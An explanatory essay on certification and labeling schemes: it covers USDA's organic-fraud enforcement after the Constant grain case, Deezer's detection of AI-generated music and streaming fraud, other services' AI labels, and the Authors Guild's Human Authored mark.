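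Organic grain can sell for two or three times the ordinary price, as Bart Pfankuch reported for South Dakota News Watch. Constant's customers mostly fed his grain to chickens and cattle, then unknowingly sold meat, milk and eggs that didn't qualify as organic either. In 2016 his sales equaled about 7 percent of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 percent of the organic soybeans. A judge sentenced him in 2019 to more than ten years in prison, and three farmers who had supplied him received between 3 and 24 months.

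In 2014, four years into the fraud, a story carried by the public broadcaster KQED reported "little evidence that fraud is widespread" in organic food. That was a fair summary of the known cases, but buyers can't recognize false organic grain, so a lack of known cases was weak evidence that the system worked.

### What changed in March 2024

USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) is a rule that companies have had to follow since March 19, 2024. USDA wrote much of it in response to particular frauds.

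| Weak point | What happened | Requirement since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders needed no certificate | A South Dakota business lost its certification, and the people behind it set up new brokerages to continue the fraud | Most businesses that trade, import or repackage organic goods need certification |
| Imports could arrive without a certificate for the shipment | Three shiploads from the Black Sea region in 2017 began as ordinary corn and soybeans | Every organic import needs a certificate |
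| Sellers could sell more than they grew | Constant sold other farmers' grain as his own | Inspectors must compare quantities and trace goods back to the last certified business |
| Sellers could prepare for inspections | Unannounced visits were optional | Each certifier must make unannounced visits to at least 5 percent of its clients a year |

To get an import certificate, an exporter applies to its certifying agent, which checks the product before issuing one. This moves the first check to the exporting country. In one of the 2017 cases, about 21 million pounds of soybeans falsely labeled organic had reached buyers before anyone discovered the fraud.

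The 5 percent minimum for unannounced visits is low. If a certifier chose clients at random, a farm would have a 30 percent chance of at least one in seven years, which is how long Constant's fraud lasted. Certifiers can do better by choosing risky clients or following up complaints. They may also give up to four hours' notice, which is too short to move a silo of corn but might be enough to alter some records.

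USDA expected the rule to cost businesses about $19 million a year and bring benefits of about $33 million. The benefits depend on how much fraud the rule prevents, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured that since 2024. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* says that the staff of USDA's organic program has doubled since 2017, which gives the program more people to enforce the rule.

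### A mass balance, worked through

Inspectors use the same kind of mass balance for grain as for Parmigiano Reggiano. On a farm, the quantities should satisfy

opening stock + harvest + purchases = sales + own use + losses + closing stock

In this invented example, a farm has 400 acres of certified organic corn. It starts the year with 4,000 bushels and buys 6,000 from another organic farm. It sells 80,000, feeds 2,000 to its own cattle, loses none and ends the year with 3,000. The harvest must therefore have been

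80,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 − 4,000 − 6,000 = 75,000 bushels

or 187.5 bushels an acre. If organic fields nearby yield about 120 bushels, the farm should have harvested 48,000, and 27,000 bushels have no explanation. If the farmer bought them as ordinary corn at $4 and sold them as organic at $8, the fraud brought in an extra $108,000.

A careful cheat would try to make the records add up, so inspectors need more than one check.

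| How the farmer covers up the 27,000 bushels | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't, and records the true harvest of 48,000 | The mass balance |
| Records a harvest of 75,000 | A comparison with normal yields |
| Invents a purchase from another organic farm | The other farm's sales records |

USDA requires the mass balance but only recommends the comparison with normal yields. That seems a serious gap, because writing down a larger harvest is the easiest way to make the figures match. Yields also vary, and if an inspector accepts anything up to 20 percent above the local average, this farm could add 9,600 bushels of ordinary corn every year without raising questions.

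Constant's fraud was far too big to hide in that margin. He sold about 1.6 million bushels a year. At 120 bushels an acre, that would take about 13,700 acres of corn, and more if some of the crop was soybeans, which yield less. USDA says the new checks would have helped expose him earlier, which is plausible if the inspector sees all the sales. A farmer who leaves some buyers out of the books can still pass a mass balance, and an inspector could find the missing sales only in those buyers' records.

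Checking quantities also won't catch a farmer who breaks the rules on their own land and sells only what they grow. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, used treated seed, which the organic rules forbid, and received 33 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*. Catching that kind of violation takes seed receipts, a field visit or a tip from someone who knows the farm.

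### Certifiers paid by the farms they inspect

Organic farms pay their certifiers and can usually choose among several. A certifier that rejects a farm loses that farm's fee, and other farms may choose a competitor if it becomes known for being strict. Parmigiano Reggiano dairies, by contrast, can't switch certifiers.

Defenders of the system reply that accreditation gives certifiers a reason to be strict. Suppose a certifier earns a fee k from a dishonest client, its accreditation is worth V, and going easy on that client adds q to the chance of losing the accreditation. Leniency pays only when

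k > q × V

If the client pays $2,000 and the accreditation is worth $2 million, leniency is unprofitable once q, the chance that it leads to losing the accreditation, exceeds 0.1 percent. The threat of revocation can therefore be a strong deterrent even if USDA rarely carries it out. But if USDA never audits a certifier properly, q is close to zero and the certifier makes more money by being lenient.

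USDA's experience abroad suggests that supervision matters a great deal. Until 2021, an Indian government body accredited the certifiers that approved Indian farms for the US organic label. USDA ended the arrangement because its audits had repeatedly found the controls too weak, and gave farms and companies 18 months to find a USDA-accredited certifier. Certified operations fell from 4,023 to 1,471. In the Black Sea region, USDA compared harvests with expected yields and investigated suspicious suppliers, and at least 180 operations, or 60 percent, lost their certification.

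Not all of those operations were dishonest. Some Indian farms may have found the new certifiers too expensive or decided that the American market wasn't worth the trouble. The figures also can't show that client fees caused the earlier leniency, because the change in India was in who supervised the certifiers, and farms generally pay their certifiers under either arrangement.

An experiment outside the food industry tested the payment system more directly. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed payment, choice and supervision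 together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. USDA's 2024 rule strengthened supervision and set minimum qualifications for inspectors, but farms still choose and pay their own certifiers.

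## Deezer and human-authored marks: labeling by those who gain from it

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, runs its own software on incoming tracks and labels those it judges to be fully AI-generated. The uploader doesn't decide whether listeners see a label, whereas an organic farm can pick its own certifier. The Authors Guild, a US professional organization for writers, licenses a "Human Authored" mark to people who write their own books. Deezer and these writers expect to gain from their labels, while most people who upload AI content don't expect to gain from labeling it.

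### What happens to an AI-generated song on Deezer

Deezer began detecting AI music at the start of 2025 and labeling it that June. Writing for the company, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it had found more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. In October, nearly 90,000 arrived each day, making up more than half of all new music on peak days. A year earlier, Deezer (2025) had put the figure at just over 50,000 a day, or 34 percent of new music.

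Deezer keeps labeled songs on the service but doesn't recommend them or include them in its editorial playlists. By the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that hides them from search results. It will also delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which usually means that software was playing the song instead of a listener.

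### How false streams take money from musicians

Streaming services generally set aside part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to how often each song is played. In the simplest version, an uploader whose songs get n of the month's N streams receives

R × n / N

where R is the royalty pool. A fraudster uploads songs, has software play them and collects a share. Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes schemes that involve thousands of AI-generated songs. Generating that many costs little, and spreading the false plays across them keeps any one song from looking suspicious.

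In an invented example, a pool of €10 million is split evenly across a billion streams, so each stream earns one cent. If 2 percent of the streams are of AI-generated songs and 85 percent of those streams are fraudulent, fraudsters collect €170,000. If the service excludes the 17 million fraudulent streams, each remaining stream earns about 1.7 percent more.

Deezer pays nothing for the false streams it detects, but an uploader still earns royalties when a real person plays an AI-generated song. Labeling the song does little to prevent false streams, because software can play a labeled song as easily as an unlabeled one. Detecting AI-generated songs presumably helps by showing Deezer which tracks to watch for false streams.

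### What Deezer gains

In this simple version, false streams cost Deezer nothing directly, because the royalty pool stays the same size and musicians and record companies lose the money. But Deezer needs record companies to supply its music, and it has found ways to earn money from the detector. Sacem, the French royalty agency, licensed it in January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* reports that Deezer also offers a free tool that scans playlists from any streaming service for AI tracks, and alongside it invites users to move their libraries to Deezer.

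Deezer sells a detector and benefits from alarming statistics, so its figures deserve some caution. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had AI-generated music in their playlists, but a person needed only one such track to be counted.

Rivals report similar upload figures, though. On Tidal, 43 percent of the tracks submitted over 90 days were fully AI-generated, according to *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026). Apple Music puts the share at over a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). Deezer's listening figures are consistent with Apple's. If 85 percent of Deezer's AI streams are false, genuine plays of AI music make up between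 0.15 and 0.45 percent of its total streams.

### How well the detector works

Many AI music generators first produce a song in compressed form, then use a decoder to turn it into sound. The decoder leaves faint, regular patterns that software can find without judging whether the music sounds human. For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin ran 25,000 real tracks through several decoders and trained software to tell the originals from the copies. The software was right 99.8 percent of the time, but when the researchers shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, it caught fewer than 4 percent of the copies from six of the nine decoder settings.

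*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested a later method from Deezer's researchers. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on AI and human music, was 97.6 percent under standard conditions, but it did worse on less familiar material.

| Tracks tested | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human music from a separate archive | Flagged as AI | 5.6% |
| AI-generated music saved as MP3 | Missed | 12.3% |
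| Human music remixed by AI | Missed | 36.8% |
| AI-generated music with its pitch or timing changed | Missed | 93.6% |

The remixes are a gray area, because Deezer labels only music that is fully AI-generated.

Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page, advertises a false positive rate below 0.01 percent. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, that means fewer than 9 wrong labels a day, compared with about 5,000 at the rate in the MUSEBENCH test. Musicians would probably have complained about that many, so the live system's error rate is probably much closer to Deezer's figure. Liu and colleagues tested the published method on ten-second excerpts, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company has measured the live system.

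The tracks the software missed are harder to dismiss. Afchar and colleagues restored high accuracy by retraining the software on altered music, but warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method". Honey adulterators similarly kept finding methods that laboratory tests didn't detect.

Deezer has also left some popular AI music unlabeled. A report leaked from a major record company in December 2026 named popular AI artists, including Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, who had no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube (Lee, 2026, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*). Some of the unlabeled tracks had millions of plays (Houghton, 2026, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*). Deezer's detector may have failed, or Deezer may have classed the songs as only partly AI-generated. Record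 companies are now checking the services' labels, much as cheese consortia check shops.

A musician can lose recommendations, and therefore income, because of a wrong label. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) recommends that anyone using such detectors give artists a way to challenge the result.

### Spotify, Apple Music and Tidal

| Service | What it labels | Who identifies it | Consequence |
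|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Deezer's detector | No recommendations |
| Spotify | Artist profiles that appear to show an AI-generated person | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | No recommendations by default |
| Apple Music | Music with "a material portion" made by AI | Record companies and distributors | A "Made With AI" label, due in late 2026 |
| Tidal | Fully AI-generated tracks | Tidal's own systems | No royalties since summer 2026; a ban from December 9 |

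Spotify's "AI Persona" badge, introduced in September 2026, describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A real singer whose songs come entirely from a generator wouldn't get the badge, while a human guitarist who performs behind a realistic AI-generated face might. Spotify reviews profiles with larger audiences first, which makes sense when most AI songs have no listeners, and artists can appeal against a badge. For the music itself, Spotify relies on voluntary "AI Credits", and artists submit tens of thousands of them a day.

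Apple's rule depends on declarations, but they come from distributors that deliver music regularly and want to keep doing so. They have more to lose from a false declaration than an anonymous uploader on a social platform does. Apple must also have its own way of recognizing AI music, because it says how much it receives.

Tidal's ban removes the need for a label but makes wrongly flagging a musician more serious, because the musician is then removed from the service. Tidal expects to delete about 29 million tracks. It says 96 percent of the AI-generated songs there have never been played, which means few listeners will notice.

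Because of these differences, the same song can be labeled on one service and not on another. According to Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026), a coalition led by the record industry groups RIAA and IFPI has proposed two common labels, one for AI-generated music and one for AI-assisted music.

### Who may call a book "Human Authored"

The Authors Guild introduced its mark in January 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reported that at first only members could use it, and only for single-author books. In 2026 the Guild opened it to other authors of books published in the United States, for $10 a title, and to publishers. The Society of Authors handles books published in the United Kingdom.

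Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets out how much AI help an author may use.

| Use of AI | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Yes |
| Making an index or suggesting a title | Yes |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Only at a very high level |
| Developing characters and plot | No, as contrary to the mark's spirit |
| Rewriting full sentences | No, beyond a trifling amount |
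| Cover art | Not on a cover that carries the mark |

The rule on rewriting is clearer than the rule on plot, because the formal definition covers only the text. An author who took a plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence themselves would seem to meet the definition while going against the scheme's purpose.

By early 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The article says authors submit their work for third-party verification, but the outside company checks only the author's identity, and nobody inspects the book.

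### A signature in place of an inspection

A dishonest author can sign the form falsely. The Guild responds that it knows of no reliable test for AI-written text, and that publishing already depends on signed promises. Authors routinely guarantee to their publishers that a book is original, and publishers rely on that guarantee without checking it.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A publisher knows its author and can sue over a broken contract, while a reader who buys a falsely marked book may never find out. Outsiders can also prove plagiarism by finding the original text, but an AI-written novel has no original. If somebody suspects the book and sues, the lawsuit might still turn up evidence, because an American court can order the author to hand over drafts and chatbot records.

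The Guild also guards against misuse by limiting authors to ten titles a year without special permission, numbering each book and listing it in a public database. Misusing the mark breaches the license, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be consumer fraud. The Guild says any benefit from misuse "will most certainly be offset by the risks".

Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the mark would earn a dishonest author an extra $200 on each of ten AI-written books, or $1,900 in total after fees. If a court would award $50,000, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of having to pay the award is at least 3.8 percent. The limit on titles helps by keeping the possible gain small, especially for people who generate hundreds of books.

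### Do buyers pay more for human work?

There seems to be no good evidence yet that buyers pay more for books or music certified as human-made. Streaming subscribers usually pay the same fee whatever they play, so the small audience for AI music doesn't show whether they would pay more for human-made music. Several services have also stopped recommending AI songs, so the audience's size isn't a clean measure of preference either. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*, reports that platforms are betting AI music's low share may not last.

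Surveys show some demand for human work, though respondents didn't have to pay for what they said they preferred. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80 percent wanted labels on AI music, but only 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs, down from 45 percent in 2025. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) cites research by the data company Luminate that found falling interest in AI music, particularly among younger listeners.

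Any extra price for human-made music would probably depend more on the label than on the sound. Deezer's 2025 survey included a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, and 97 percent of participants couldn't tell which was which. People do sometimes pay for a quality they can't perceive, as with organic food. A bookseller could test whether they would do so for a human-authored mark by offering the same novel with and without it at several prices.

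### The marks compared with a protected cheese

Spotify also marks human artists, with a badge called "Verified by Spotify". *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists* (That Eric Alper) lists the conditions: steady listener activity, compliance with Spotify's policies, and signs of a real artist, such as concert dates.

| | Parmigiano Reggiano | Human Authored | Verified by Spotify |
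|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Place, feed and method | Human-written text with trifling AI help | A real artist with an established audience |
| Check before use | Inspection of the dairy and every wheel | Author's identity | Artist's profile and activity |
| Who pays | Dairies, through fees and contributions | The Guild and nonmembers | Spotify |
| Legal force | Authorities must act against misuse | The Guild can sue | Spotify's own rules |

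The Guild has a reasonably clear specification but much less money than a cheese consortium. It says enforcement costs can easily reach six figures. Members paid nothing to register titles, and even a $10 fee on all of the first 5,000 would have raised only $50,000. Authors may also lack the price premium that pays for the dairies' inspections.

The mark's legal protection also has a gap like the one Swiss Gruyère makers face. The Guild can stop people from using its logo without a license, but it can't use its trademark against a phrase like "written without AI," which honest authors also need. Someone who falsely prints that phrase on a cover may still be breaking consumer law.

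The Guild agrees that AI-generated books, rather than human-written ones, should carry labels, and has campaigned since 2023 for a law requiring this. Until enough human authors use the Guild's mark, readers can't tell whether a book without it was written by a person or by AI. A missing badge on Spotify is already more informative, because more than 99 percent of the artists its listeners actively search for are verified. But a new human musician without a steady audience can't get the badge, so listeners can't distinguish them from an AI act that nobody has identified.
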